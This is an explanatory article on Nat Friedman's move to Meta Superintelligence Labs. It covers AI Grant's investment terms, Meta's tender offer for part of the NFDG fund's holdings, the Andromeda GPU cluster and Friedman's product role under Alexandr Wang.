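# Nat Friedman at Meta Superintelligence Labs: his product role, the NFDG deal and AI Grant

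## Friedman, AI Grant and Meta's AI effort before June 2025

Nat Friedman is an American software executive and investor. In mid-2025, Meta hired him to run AI products and applied research in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), under its head, Alexandr Wang. Meta also offered to buy up to 49% of the holdings of NFDG, the venture firm Friedman ran with another investor, Daniel Gross. The pair also ran AI Grant, an accelerator that gives very young companies money and help in return for a stake. By the time Meta hired Friedman, he and Gross had backed many of the best-known AI startups, and Meta's own AI work was going badly.

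Friedman, born in 1977, has spent most of his career on tools for programmers. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology he befriended the programmer Miguel de Icaza, and in 1999 the two founded Ximian, which made desktop software for the free operating system Linux. Novell bought Ximian in 2003, and Friedman stayed there until 2010. He and de Icaza then started Xamarin, a maker of tools for writing mobile apps, which Microsoft bought in 2016. Two years later Microsoft agreed to pay $7.5 billion for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, and put Friedman in charge of it from October 2018. Under him GitHub launched Copilot, an assistant that completes lines of code as a programmer types. SiliconANGLE's *Meta targets former GitHub CEO Nat Friedman* (2025) ranks Copilot among the earliest and most successful products of its kind, and puts GitHub's value at an estimated $16.5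 billion by the time he left. OpenAI had trained the model behind Copilot, and GitHub turned it into a product, which is probably the closest thing in Friedman's record to his later job at Meta. In November 2021 he handed over to Thomas Dohmke and turned to investing with Gross.

Before he became an investor, Gross worked on AI at Apple, which had bought his personal-assistant startup, Cue, in 2013. In 2024, while still investing with Friedman, he co-founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist.

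### AI Grant

Friedman and Gross started AI Grant in 2017, before the AI boom, initially to give out small research grants. According to AI Grant, the money went to 36 people, some of whom later founded companies, including the language-model developer Cohere.

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Friedman and Gross relaunched AI Grant as an investment programme for companies. They reasoned that AI research had become abundant but hardly anyone was building good products with it. They wanted founders who cared about users, and they thought startups had an opening because "big companies are not good at inventing new products". A large firm has the users, data and money, they conceded, but a new product may threaten its reputation or fall between the responsibilities of two vice-presidents. Three years later Friedman took a job developing AI products at one such firm,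 Meta.

Each company got $250,000, according to AI Grant's own terms. The money came through a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"), in which the investor pays now and receives shares later, at a price that depends on the company's next proper funding round. Most investors who use a SAFE ask for a cap, which is a ceiling on the valuation at which their money converts into shares, or for a discount on the share price. AI Grant asked for neither, which made its terms generous to founders. If a startup's next round valued it at $25 million, AI Grant's $250,000 would buy about 1% of the company, compared with about 2.5% under a $10 million cap. AI Grant's one protection was a "most favoured nation" clause, which lets an early investor claim any better terms that the company gives on a later SAFE.

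Microsoft also offered companies in the first batch, which took applications until 1 October 2022, $250,000 of credit on Azure, its cloud service. It raised that to $350,000 for the second batch, in the summer of 2023. OpenAI, Cohere and the speech-recognition company AssemblyAI each added $50,000 of credit for their own services, and several others put in smaller amounts, so a company in the second batch received more than twice as much in credits as in cash. The funding directory Granted AI, a weaker source, lists a larger package, with $250,000 of partner credits on top of Microsoft's. Founders also got a weekend in San Francisco with advisers and each other. Anyone could apply, even without credentials or a company, but winners had to set up a Delaware corporation before they could take the money.

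AI Grant lists 26 companies in its first batch. Two became famous: Perplexity, a search engine that answers questions in prose, and Cursor, an AI code editor. Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs* also names the video generator Pika, the note-taking app Granola and Browserbase as notable alumni. It calls them all batchmates, but the last three aren't on AI Grant's first-batch list, so they must have joined later.

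Friedman and Gross put $10 million of their own money into the programme, which invested through a company called AI Grant LLC. At $250,000 per investment, the first batch would have used $6.5 million of that. The legal structure matters for later events because a stake owned by AI Grant LLC does not belong to a venture fund with outside investors, even if Friedman and Gross run both.

### NFDG and its first fund

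NFDG, named after its founders' initials, was the fund with outside investors. AI Grant told applicants that "Nat and Daniel separately invest in startups", usually as lead investor and in amounts from $1 million to $100 million. A founder could therefore take $250,000 from AI Grant and later seek a much larger investment from the same two people.

The Meta deal is hard to understand without knowing how venture funds work. A fund's investors, such as pension funds, university endowments and rich families, are called limited partners. Each commits a sum, say $10 million. The managers choose which companies to back and draw the money in instalments as they find them, so after two years a fund might have drawn $7 million of that commitment and invested most of it. The managers usually take a yearly fee and a share of the profits, often about a fifth.

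The limited partner then owns a share of the fund's net asset value, the estimated worth of its holdings minus its debts. The managers base the estimate largely on the latest price anyone has paid for shares in each company. If a fund pays $5 million for 5% of a startup, and a new investor later invests at a $2 billion valuation, the fund can value its stake at up to $100 million (less if the startup has issued new shares in between). The limited partners wait for cash until the startup is sold or lists on a stock exchange, which can take ten years, and they generally cannot sell their place in the fund without the managers' consent. Valuations can also fall in the meantime.

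NFDG raised about $1.1 billion in 2023, a large first fund for a firm with two named partners. In June 2025 The Information reported that the fund had raised more than $1 billion two years earlier and, citing one unnamed person, that NFDG was by then "worth billions of dollars on paper".

NFDG's exact holdings are harder to establish. SiliconANGLE names the payments company Stripe, the chatbot maker Character, the machine-learning toolmaker Weights and Biases, and Perplexity. But press lists of "NFDG companies" may well mix the fund's holdings with AI Grant's and the two men's personal ones. Perplexity was in AI Grant's first batch, and in 2022, before NFDG had raised its fund, Microsoft was already describing Gross as an early investor in Stripe.

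### Andromeda

NFDG also attracted founders with a supercomputer. Training an AI model takes large numbers of GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and in 2023 startups had trouble getting them. The big cloud companies wanted multi-year contracts, while smaller providers missed deadlines or served larger customers first. Even Microsoft, which builds its own data centres, was spending about $200 million a month by October 2024 to rent GPUs from newer specialist firms, according to *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024).

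Friedman and Gross responded with the Andromeda Cluster. NFDG committed more than $100 million up front, according to a Forbes figure repeated by Upstarts Media, and had more than 4,000 GPUs by early 2024. It leased the capacity from CoreWeave and other providers, so it did not carry the risk of owning hardware that loses value. Andromeda took a small margin. A startup needs many GPUs for the few weeks of a training run and then hardly any, so it is cheaper for a group of companies to share one large block than for each to sign its own long lease.

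Demand soon exceeded the cluster's capacity, and the staff began phoning telecom companies and cryptocurrency miners to look for spare chips. Upstarts Media compares the operation in 2023 to a 1980s Wall Street trading desk. On the Friday before Thanksgiving that year, Gross called Wil Moushey, a founder whose startup had just shut down, offered him the job of running the operation, and asked for an answer by Monday. Moushey accepted. In 2024 Andromeda's annualized revenue was more than $50 million.

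Accounts differ slightly on whom the cluster was for. *Andromeda*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, says it served NFDG's portfolio and "specifically recipients of their AI Grant". The company Andromeda, in *A view from billions of GPU-Hours*, mentions only the pair's venture portfolio. The company's broader description fits better. Many of the first users came from AI Grant, but the voice-generation company ElevenLabs came from the wider portfolio, and AI Grant's site mentions it only as a donor of credits. AI Grant also gave time on the cluster to open-source projects in which it held no stake.

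Friedman and Gross gave founders who got into AI Grant in 2023 a first cheque, a route to a much bigger one, and access to scarce chips. This made them unusually well informed about which AI products were working, which would make them attractive to a large company with a product problem.

### Why Meta was hiring

Meta had such a problem by the spring of 2025. Its AI strategy relied on Llama, a family of language models that anyone could download. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive with closed ones and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

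Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on a Saturday in early April. Huang and Palazzolo report in *Llama 4's Rocky Debut* that LMArena, which ranks chatbots by having people vote between pairs of answers, placed a version of Maverick first among open models. Within days, Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, pointed out that this was not the version Meta had released, according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. Zuckerberg later admitted that Meta had entered a variant tuned for LMArena, according to The Decoder. Codersera's *Why Llama 4 Is a Disaster* puts the tuned variant second on the overall leaderboard and the public model at roughly 32nd, though Codersera is a vendor's blog and the exact ranks deserve some doubt.

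Some developers also found that the models answered poorly when given very long texts, and one showed Llama 4 losing to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on coding tasks. Hobbyists, who had been among Llama's most loyal users, could no longer run it easily. *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew the objection that even Scout, the smallest version, had 109 billion parameters and would at best barely fit on expensive home hardware when compressed.

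The largest model, Behemoth, was not released. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, summarised a May 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify a release, and that the date had slipped from April to June and then to "fall or later". Meta had never publicly promised a date, but its shares fell more than 3% on the day of the report. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the company was planning capital spending of up to $72 billion that year, most of it for AI. The Journal also reported that executives blamed the Llama 4 team and that Meta was considering "significant management changes" in its AI product group.

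Meta then brought in leadership from outside, hiring Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in June 2025 as part of a deal in which it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. Scale supplies labelled data for training AI models. Meta took just under half of Scale, although several reports called the deal an acquisition. Benzinga's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta Reportedly Looking to Hire Former GitHub CEO Nat Friedman* notes that Wang kept his seat on Scale's board. According to the newsletter StrictlyVC, Meta had earlier tried and failed to buy Perplexity, an AI Grant company, and Safe Superintelligence, Gross's own company.

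Meta was also bidding for individual researchers. That June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making a competitor look desperate, but few doubt that the offers were large.

Friedman already knew the people making these decisions. In May 2024 Zuckerberg had named him to the Meta Advisory Group, along with Patrick Collison of Stripe, Tobi Lütke of Shopify and the investor Charlie Songhurst. Meta describes the members as outsiders whom its managers occasionally consult about technology and product plans. They were unpaid, and a Meta spokesperson said in a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV that they had no fiduciary duty, which legally requires directors to put the company's interests first. Friedman, an active investor in AI startups, was therefore hearing about Meta's plans under looser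 rules than a board member would have faced. Songhurst later moved from the group to Meta's board.

How much advice Friedman gave, and on what, is not public, but Zuckerberg thought the year had been useful preparation. In his 30 June 2025 memo announcing the hire, quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* (Goldman, 2025), he wrote that Friedman "already has a good sense of our road map". Friedman also knew Wang. He was a longtime investor in Scale and had co-hosted a private security summit for the company in Utah in November 2023. Wang had been listed on AI Grant's site since at least 2023, alongside Collison and Lütke. The Information broke the news of Meta's talks with Friedman and Gross on 18 June 2025, about a week after the Scale deal.

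## Meta's offer for NFDG's holdings and the effect on AI Grant

On 18 June 2025, The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that Meta was in advanced talks to hire both Friedman and Gross and was also discussing buying a large part of NFDG's holdings, which would give the fund's limited partners cash. The Information expected Gross to work mostly on AI products and Friedman to have a broader remit. It could not learn the financial terms, but wrote that a partial buyout "could cost more than $1 billion" (quoted in Siegler, *Meta Hackquires a VC Fund*). Some outlets left out the "could". *Meta in talks to buy out AI venture fund* (2025), for example, reported that Meta was negotiating to buy part of the fund "for over $1 billion".

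Meta didn't confirm any of this. It didn't immediately reply to Reuters (Varghese, *Meta in talks to hire former GitHub CEO Nat Friedman*), and a spokesperson told Axios' *Pro Rata* (2025) only that the company would share more about its superintelligence effort "in the coming weeks". By 20 June, though, CNBC had multiple sources saying that Meta would get a stake in NFDG. According to CNBC's report, which OODA Loop excerpts, Zuckerberg first tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and to hire Ilya Sutskever, who refused both offers. Soon afterwards, Zuckerberg began negotiating with Gross, Safe Superintelligence's chief executive.

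### Gross leaves Safe Superintelligence

Gross's position was awkward because his fund had invested in Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company he ran. SSI (2025), the company's updates page, lists NFDG among the investors in its $1 billion round of September 2024. In April 2025 the company raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, without having released a product. Siegler calls the stake NFDG's "crown jewel". If Gross left for Meta, he would weaken SSI, whose high valuation was part of what Meta was offering to pay for.

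Gross left Safe Superintelligence on 29 June. On 3 July, Sutskever told staff and investors that Gross's time at the company "has been winding down" and that Sutskever was now chief executive. He added that the company was flattered by would-be buyers' interest but would carry on alone. Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June had announced Friedman's hiring but not Gross's, probably because Gross had not yet agreed his terms, as Siegler guessed. By the evening of 3 July, SiliconANGLE's *Safe Superintelligence CEO Daniel Gross joins Meta's new AI lab* (2025) reported that Meta had hired him too.

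### The terms of the offer

Yuliya Chernova of the Wall Street Journal wrote the best account of the NFDG deal, published on or before 4 July. The offer document is not public, so most later descriptions of the terms, including those below, are based on her report.

Meta made a tender offer, which is an open offer to all of a fund's investors, known as limited partners. Each could choose how much of its stake to sell, up to the amount Meta would take. A university endowment, for example, could sell to raise cash, or keep its whole stake if it expected the startups to keep growing.

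Meta would buy at most 49% of the holdings, the same percentage it had just bought of Scale AI. The accounts of this deal don't give the rule for what would happen if the limited partners wanted to sell more than that. Buyers in tender offers usually cut every seller back in proportion. If that rule applied and the limited partners had together offered 70% of the holdings, each would have sold 70% of what it offered (49 divided by 70).

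The reports don't explain the ceiling either. Siegler wondered what the government would think of Meta buying stakes, even minority ones, in dozens of AI startups at once. Meta had reason to be careful that summer because it was waiting for judgment in an antitrust case in which the US Federal Trade Commission wanted it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The trial had ended in late May, and the court ruled in Meta's favour in November.

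Meta would own part of the fund, which would keep its shares in the startups. Meta would get no information or governance rights in those companies, so their founders would not have to send it their financial accounts, give it a board seat or ask for its vote. According to SaaStr's *The Unlikely Journey of One Of Silicon Valley's Fastest-Growing Debut Venture Funds*, Meta would not appear on the startups' lists of shareholders.

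The remaining terms covered how NFDG would operate after losing both of its named partners. The firm released investors from their commitments to a planned second fund of $1.5 billion. It would make no "net new" investments from the first fund, which probably means that it could still put more money into companies it had already invested in, as funds often do to stop later investors from diluting their stakes. NFDG's remaining staff would manage the portfolio, with advice from John Collison, a co-founder of Stripe, and Matt Huang, a co-founder of the investment firm Paradigm.

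Both advisers had ties to the companies involved. Stripe appears in press lists of NFDG's holdings, and Collison's brother Patrick had served with Friedman on the Meta Advisory Group. Huang's firm later became Andromeda's main outside backer.

### Why the price was unusual

Meta offered to pay full net asset value. Limited partners who leave a venture fund early rarely get that much, because buyers usually want a discount for the long wait and uncertain valuations.

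A limited partner that had committed $10 million to NFDG would have had about $5 million invested, since the fund had invested about half its money. That stake would have grown about fourfold, to $20 million before fees and the managers' share of the profit. Meta was offering the full $20 million about two years after the fund began, while a buyer who wanted a 20% discount would have paid $16 million.

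An ordinary buyer would have had extra reasons to want a discount. The two people who had picked the investments were leaving, and Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion valuation dated from when Gross still ran it. SaaStr puts the company's previous valuation at $5 billion, so its rise may account for much of the fund's fourfold growth, though the size of NFDG's stake isn't public.

Meta probably accepted the price because it mainly wanted Friedman and Gross. Siegler argues that the limited partners needed a payout so that they wouldn't try to block the arrangement, and that people tend to sue when they feel a deal has changed unexpectedly. Many venture funds also have a "key person" clause, which stops new investments if named managers leave. Investors had backed NFDG largely for the two men, and a generous exit was a way to compensate those investors for losing them.

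Meta would get assets for its money, so only the premium over what another buyer would have paid counts as a cost of the hire. With a 20% discount on a purchase of about $1.1 billion, that premium comes to a little over $200 million. This rough figure excludes the two men's pay.

### Checking the $1 billion figure

NFDG had invested about half of its $1.1 billion, or $550 million. Fourfold growth brings that to $2.2 billion, 49% of which is about $1.08 billion. This is consistent with the "more than $1 billion" that The Information reported in June, before the Journal published the terms.

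The calculation matches less closely than it seems to, because it leaves out the managers' share of the profit. The gain on paper was $1.65 billion. If Friedman and Gross were due a fifth of that, $330 million of the portfolio's value belonged to them and $1.87 billion to the limited partners. Buying 49% of the limited partners' part would then cost about $916 million. Siegler guesses that the managers' share was a quarter, which would lower the price to about $876 million. But the fourfold figure may already exclude the managers' share, in which case there is nothing to subtract.

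Fees and uninvested cash matter less. A typical 2% yearly fee on $1.1 billion is $22 million, or $44 million over two years. Any uninvested cash in the fund would add to its net asset value, but funds draw money in instalments, so most of the uninvested half had probably never left the limited partners' accounts. Siegler counts that half as money going back to them, which makes their payout look larger than it was. The sum is also based on a sale of the full 49%, but the limited partners may have sold less.

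Siegler also estimated that Friedman and Gross would each earn $62.5 million from the part Meta bought and another $250 million, on paper, from the rest. The second figure is too high even on his own assumptions, because he values the remaining half of the portfolio as if it were the whole. A fifth of the $1.65 billion gain would be $165 million each if the two men split it evenly and shared none of it with staff. It is unclear from the reported terms whether they kept this share or sold it to Meta.

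### Conflicts of interest

Meta was offering to buy into startups that might compete with it, and was hiring the two investors who knew those startups best. For example, in September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated short videos that competes with Pika, an AI video company Friedman had backed.

Meta's financial interest in such a company would be tiny. If NFDG held 5% of a startup worth $1 billion, Meta's share of that stake would be worth at most $24.5 million. Meta takes in about that much every hour, based on its reported revenue of $56.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026. It would hardly compete less aggressively for that amount, and without votes or a board seat it could not use its stake to hold the competitor back.

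A competitor's plans could be worth much more to Meta than the shares, and the ban on information rights helps keep them from Meta. Limited partners often receive reports on individual companies, and Meta gave that up. Meta would still need the fund's total value to know what its stake was worth, but it could learn little about Pika from that figure.

The ban doesn't cover what Friedman and Gross already knew. Startups regularly tell their investors how fast they are growing, what they plan to release and how long their money will last. If Pika did so before July 2025, Friedman took that knowledge to Meta, and the terms of the tender offer couldn't change that. He may have stopped receiving updates once he joined, and such information becomes outdated within months in AI. Nothing public suggests that he used anything confidential from Pika, but for at least the first few months, founders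 had to trust him not to use what he knew.

He also has a personal financial interest. Upstarts Media counts Pika among the AI Grant companies, and AI Grant invested its two founders' own money. As far as the reports show, the tender offer covered only NFDG. Friedman could therefore be overseeing a Meta product while owning part of a company that the product might hurt. His employment contract may require him to step aside from some decisions or have someone else manage his holdings, but neither he nor Meta has published such an arrangement.

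Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had refused to sell itself to Meta, but the purchase would have given Meta an indirect interest in it. The Information had reported in June that the stakes "could include SSI".

### Whether the purchase closed

Neither Meta nor NFDG appears to have announced that the purchase was completed. SaaStr writes that "the deal was done in less than a week", but its timeline ends with the news of the offer and NFDG's website going offline in July 2025. Investors have time to decide on a tender offer, so a report that Meta made one doesn't show that any of them accepted.

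Meta's accounts are consistent with a purchase but don't prove one. The company's investments in private companies rose from $6.1 billion at the end of 2024 to $27.5 billion at the end of 2025, according to the filings data on edgar.tools. The Scale AI deal accounts for up to $14.3 billion of the increase, which leaves about $7 billion.

Meta's report for the first quarter of 2026 breaks down part of that. At the end of 2025 the company had $1.83 billion in a joint venture to build a data centre in Louisiana, and $5.58 billion in other entities it has an interest in but doesn't control. A limited partner's stake in a venture fund would normally fall into the second group, which is easily large enough to include one worth $1.1 billion. But the report doesn't name those entities, and its note on private investments doesn't mention NFDG. A stake of that size would make up about 4% of Meta's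 private investments, so the company could well have bought it without naming it there.

The purchase probably went through, at least in part. The price was good, both men took their jobs at Meta, and no one has reported that the deal collapsed. It is not known how much the limited partners sold.

### NFDG and Andromeda without their founders

NFDG still exists. In March 2026 Upstarts Media wrote that Hersh Desai, an early Andromeda employee, was leading NFDG's investing. NeuronFeed's *NFDG*, a page from an automated tracker, lists the firm in six funding rounds, three of them in 2026, most recently a June round for the robotics company Generalist AI. These may be follow-on investments in companies NFDG had already backed, which the "no net new" rule would probably allow. The tracker doesn't distinguish them from new investments, and automated lists often get investors wrong, so this is weak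 evidence that NFDG has broken its commitment.

Andromeda has done well since its founders left. Wil Moushey, whom Gross had hired to run it, kept building the business from Miami, and it became a separate company with money from NFDG and Paradigm. Upstarts Media reports that its annualized revenue passed $100 million in 2025, about double the year before, and that it has been profitable from the start. In March 2026 it raised a new round at a $1.5 billion valuation, which brought Paradigm's total investment to $60 million. SiliconANGLE's *On-demand GPU startup Andromeda raises funding at $1.5B valuation* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much the new round alone raised.

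Andromeda now manages tens of thousands of GPUs with about 20 staff, and hopes to reach up to 100,000 during 2026. It tests chips from many providers, standardises the contracts and matches the capacity with customers. Moushey and Huang want to turn computing power into a commodity with agreed grades of quality that companies can trade like wheat.

For a new AI startup, Andromeda is now a different service from the one Friedman and Gross offered in 2023. According to Upstarts Media, its best market is companies that spend $250 million to $500 million a year on computing, a thousand times the size of an AI Grant cheque. Many of NFDG's companies are still customers, but they get no preference. Friedman and Gross have no active relationship with the business. When Gross posted in January 2026 that he was building a "compute desk" for Meta, Moushey got many calls from people who thought he might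 know something, and he told them to ask Gross.

### AI Grant since July 2025

AI Grant doesn't appear to have announced that it is closing. The clearest public statement from either founder came from Friedman, who answered "Yes" when asked whether he would stop investing. His answer applies to his own new investments, not to Gross's, and leaves open what happens to AI Grant and the stakes it already holds.

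AI Grant's websites give little indication of whether the programme has ended. An old version of the site still invites applications by 1 July 2023, the deadline for the second batch, but it had already gone two years without an update when Friedman joined Meta. An undated entry in the funding directory Granted AI lists applications for a fourth batch as closed, with a note to check for a fifth. The directory's separate entry on the open-source grants lists no current application window. There is no sign of a fifth batch by December 2026.

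AI Grant has probably stopped backing new companies, though this is an inference from Friedman's answer and the missing batch. A long gap alone would not mean much, because the programme always ran in occasional batches. The stronger reason to think it has stopped is that it depended heavily on two people who now work full-time at Meta. They supplied the money, and their reputations drew the applicants.

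The companies already in the programme keep what they received, since Friedman's departure gives AI Grant no obvious reason to ask for its $250,000 back. But they lose the chance of a much larger investment from the same two people, because Friedman has stopped investing and NFDG is not adding companies. That loss may matter a lot to a small company from a later batch with a year of money left and no other well-known backer, but it will hardly affect Perplexity and Cursor, which had long since found other investors.

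Someone must also manage the stakes, because these startups may need a signature from AI Grant LLC when they raise money or are sold. Desai's team at NFDG could be handling this, but no one has reported it, and AI Grant's old site lists only a general support address.

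## The job and its place under Alexandr Wang

In the staff memo that created Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) on 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Friedman had joined "to partner with Alex to lead MSL" and would head Meta's work on AI products and applied research. The division combined Meta's existing model-building, product and research teams with a new lab to develop the next generation of models.

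Despite the word "partner", Zuckerberg ranked Wang above Friedman even then. In his memo, reproduced in full in an unofficial copy titled *Mark Zuckerberg's memo explaining what Alexandr Wang will be running at Meta*, he named Wang chief AI officer and chose him to lead MSL, but gave Friedman no title. The Verge had already reported in June that Friedman and Gross would work under Wang.

The full text also includes the line "Nat will work with Connor to define his role going forward," where "his" could refer to either man. Connor is probably Connor Hayes, who had run Meta's AI products team since May and moved to the social network Threads later in 2025. The line could mean that Meta had hired Friedman before deciding what he would do, or that Hayes needed a new role because Friedman was taking over his old one. If Zuckerberg meant the latter, we can learn little from the line about Friedman's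 job.

In a post a few days after he started, Friedman said he aimed to make AI products that billions of people love to use, according to TBPN Digest's *Nat Friedman officially joins Meta to build AI products* (2025). The profile site YesPress quotes him as adding, "It won't happen overnight". Zuckerberg's memo said the Meta AI assistant already had more than a billion monthly users, but Meta had placed it inside apps that people opened every day anyway, so the figure didn't show that they loved it.

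For his first nine months, until Muse Spark came out in April 2026, Friedman had to run Meta's AI products without a leading in-house model. Zuckerberg planned to keep improving Llama, which powered the assistant, with versions 4.1 and 4.2 while the new lab tried to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Meta appears never to have released either version.

### The August 2025 reorganisation

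On 19 August Wang emailed staff a new structure for MSL, which split the division into four groups. In the email, which Business Insider published, he wrote that Meta had to organise around research, products and infrastructure to take superintelligence seriously.

| Group | Leader in August 2025 | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab ("to be determined") | Alexandr Wang | Trains Meta's large language models |
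| FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) | Rob Fergus | Long-term projects and basic science |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Turns models and research into features of consumer products |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Builds and runs the computing infrastructure |

Wang also dissolved AGI Foundations, the team responsible for the Llama models. Nobody lost their job in the reorganisation itself, according to an unnamed person cited in Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*.

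Goldman (2025) wrote in *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* that, under the reporting lines set out in the email, all four group leaders, including Friedman, would report to Wang. She counted Shengjia Zhao, MSL's chief scientist, as one of the four. In other accounts, Wang leads TBD Lab himself and Zhao directs the science. American Bazaar, summarising Business Insider's report, wrote that most of Meta's senior AI leaders report to Wang. All of these accounts include Friedman among those leaders.

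Friedman's position under Wang probably wasn't a demotion from partner to subordinate. The Verge's June report suggests that Meta had intended him to work under Wang from the start, and two people can lead a division together even if one is formally the other's boss. *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Mann and Huang's organisation chart for The Information, last updated on 23 January 2026, still described MSL as "co-led" by Wang and Friedman, though it showed only Wang reporting to Zuckerberg.

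Reporting to Wang doesn't indicate much about rank. Mann and Huang's chart covers just over 60 leaders and researchers, nearly 30 of whom reported directly to him. By October 2026 he had more than 200 direct reports, most of them researchers. He can't closely supervise that many people, and he has described himself as a coach who gives talented staff a good environment and lets them work on their own. As a former chief executive, Friedman presumably gets at least as much freedom as a researcher.

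### What "applied research" means

Applied research is meant to make a particular product work, rather than to make models more capable in general. Suppose Meta wants its assistant to hold a spoken conversation with someone on a noisy street. TBD Lab can supply a model that understands language well, but researchers still have to teach the system to stop talking when the user interrupts, and measure how often it mishears.

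Wang said he put this work under Friedman to bring product-focused research closer to product development. The group took over several teams, including those that had worked on the assistant, voice and media. This gave Friedman researchers as well as designers and product managers, but Wang kept control over the training of Meta's main models. If the assistant failed because the underlying model was weak, Friedman could work around the problem or ask TBD Lab to fix it.

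### Friedman, Cox and Bosworth

Friedman's group also had to work with two of Zuckerberg's longest-serving executives. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, oversees Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, runs Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's smart glasses and headsets. Most people use Meta's AI through one of these products, so Friedman's group needs Cox's staff to add an assistant feature to WhatsApp and Bosworth's engineers to add one to the glasses. Meta hasn't published any rule for who decides when these groups disagree.

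Cox had another reason to care, because he had overseen Meta's generative AI work until MSL absorbed it. Bosworth's devices were also becoming more important to Meta's AI plans. An analyst Goldman interviewed said that Zuckerberg presented glasses on a July 2025 earnings call as the main way superintelligence would enter people's daily lives.

The New York Times reported in December 2025 that by the autumn Wang openly disagreed with Cox and Bosworth. They wanted his team to train the new model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve Meta's feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first, then turn to products.

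There was a good case for each position. Advertising brought in nearly all of Meta's $46.6 billion of revenue in the quarter before the reorganisation, so a model that raised revenue by 1% would add about $466 million a quarter. A leading chatbot would take years to match that. But Llama 4 had shown the risk of having a second-rate model, even for a company with billions of users, and a model tuned to rank posts and adverts may not be much use for anything else. Outside analysts had split along similar lines in August. Daniel Newman of the Futurum Group told Goldman that he liked Meta's prospects because it depended less on research and could use AI to increase daily use and revenue. Mike Proulx of Forrester thought Meta was set on building the most powerful models, "period".

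No published account seems to put Friedman on either side of the dispute. His job gave him reasons to sympathise with both, since he needed a better model from Wang and had to get AI into the apps that Cox ran. He reported to Wang and, like Cox, worked on products, but neither fact shows whose side he took.

What Meta did next only partly fits either position. In an October 2026 interview, Wang said that MSL had organised its model development around "personal superintelligence", with personal agents as one of the main priorities. TBD Lab was therefore training models for a product by 2026, but that product was the new Muse agent rather than Instagram's feed or Meta's advertising system. Wang also said that Meta had kept the Muse team below 200 people, including those working on the model, and had stopped other departments from joining in, so Friedman had few colleagues to negotiate with,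 at least on that product.

In March 2026 Maher Saba, a vice-president from Reality Labs, took charge of a new applied AI engineering organisation that reports to Bosworth and works alongside MSL. Fortune (2026) wrote that many people saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bet on Wang by keeping product-focused AI work going while Wang pursued superintelligence. The unit's work probably overlaps more with Wang's than with Friedman's "applied research", despite the similar name, since an internal memo described it as "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster".

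### The hiring pause, job cuts and Shah's arrival

In August 2025, soon after Friedman took over his group, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had frozen hiring across its AI division after bringing in more than 50 researchers and engineers. Meta had also barred staff from moving between teams in the division. Exceptions needed Wang's permission. Meta called it "basic organizational planning". The transfer ban may have inconvenienced Friedman as much as the hiring freeze, since he couldn't easily borrow engineers from other parts of MSL.

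On 22 October Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL, roughly one in six, leaving just under 3,000 people. The cuts fell on FAIR, the infrastructure teams and the AI product teams on Friedman's side of MSL. Wang's own group, TBD Lab, where most of the expensive new recruits worked, lost nobody. Meta didn't publish a breakdown by group. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Meta may have valued product work less than model training, but the product teams had also come from an older organisation that had grown large before either man arrived.

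Five days later, on 27 October, Vishal Shah moved to MSL to lead AI products under Friedman. Shah had run Meta's metaverse work in Reality Labs since 2021 and had led product at Instagram before that. He knew how to get a feature into an app used by billions of people, and he knew the executives who would have to agree to it. Friedman, whose background was in programming tools, had neither advantage. Shah's appointment also added a layer of management between Friedman and the product teams. That would leave Friedman more time to decide what to build, although Meta hasn't explained how the two divide the work.

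### Gross moves to computing

In August 2025 the New York Times reported that Friedman and Gross would lead the development of new AI features together, according to Capital Brief. The Times cited two people with knowledge of the plans. Most other accounts of the reorganisation name Friedman alone as the group's leader.

In January 2026 Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, a company-wide effort to build data centres and secure the power and chips for them, and moved Gross there to run long-term capacity planning and supplier partnerships. Santosh Janardhan, who already ran Meta's infrastructure, was to lead the effort with him. The job was similar to what Gross had done at Andromeda, but on a much larger scale.

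Gross confirmed the change at a Stripe conference on about 30 April 2026, where he called Meta's compute strategy "one of the things I'm responsible for today" (Stripe, *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*). He may have had other duties, but no later report describes him managing consumer products. He and Friedman had largely separate jobs within about six months of arriving at Meta.

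### Friedman's position in late 2026

Wang's October 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra is the best evidence of what Friedman does day to day. In a Chinese translation of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang says that he works closely with Friedman and that Friedman helped write Zuckerberg's 2025 memo on personal superintelligence. Wang dates the memo to June, but he may be thinking of Zuckerberg's public letter titled "Personal Superintelligence", released at the end of July, since the June memo was mostly about staffing.

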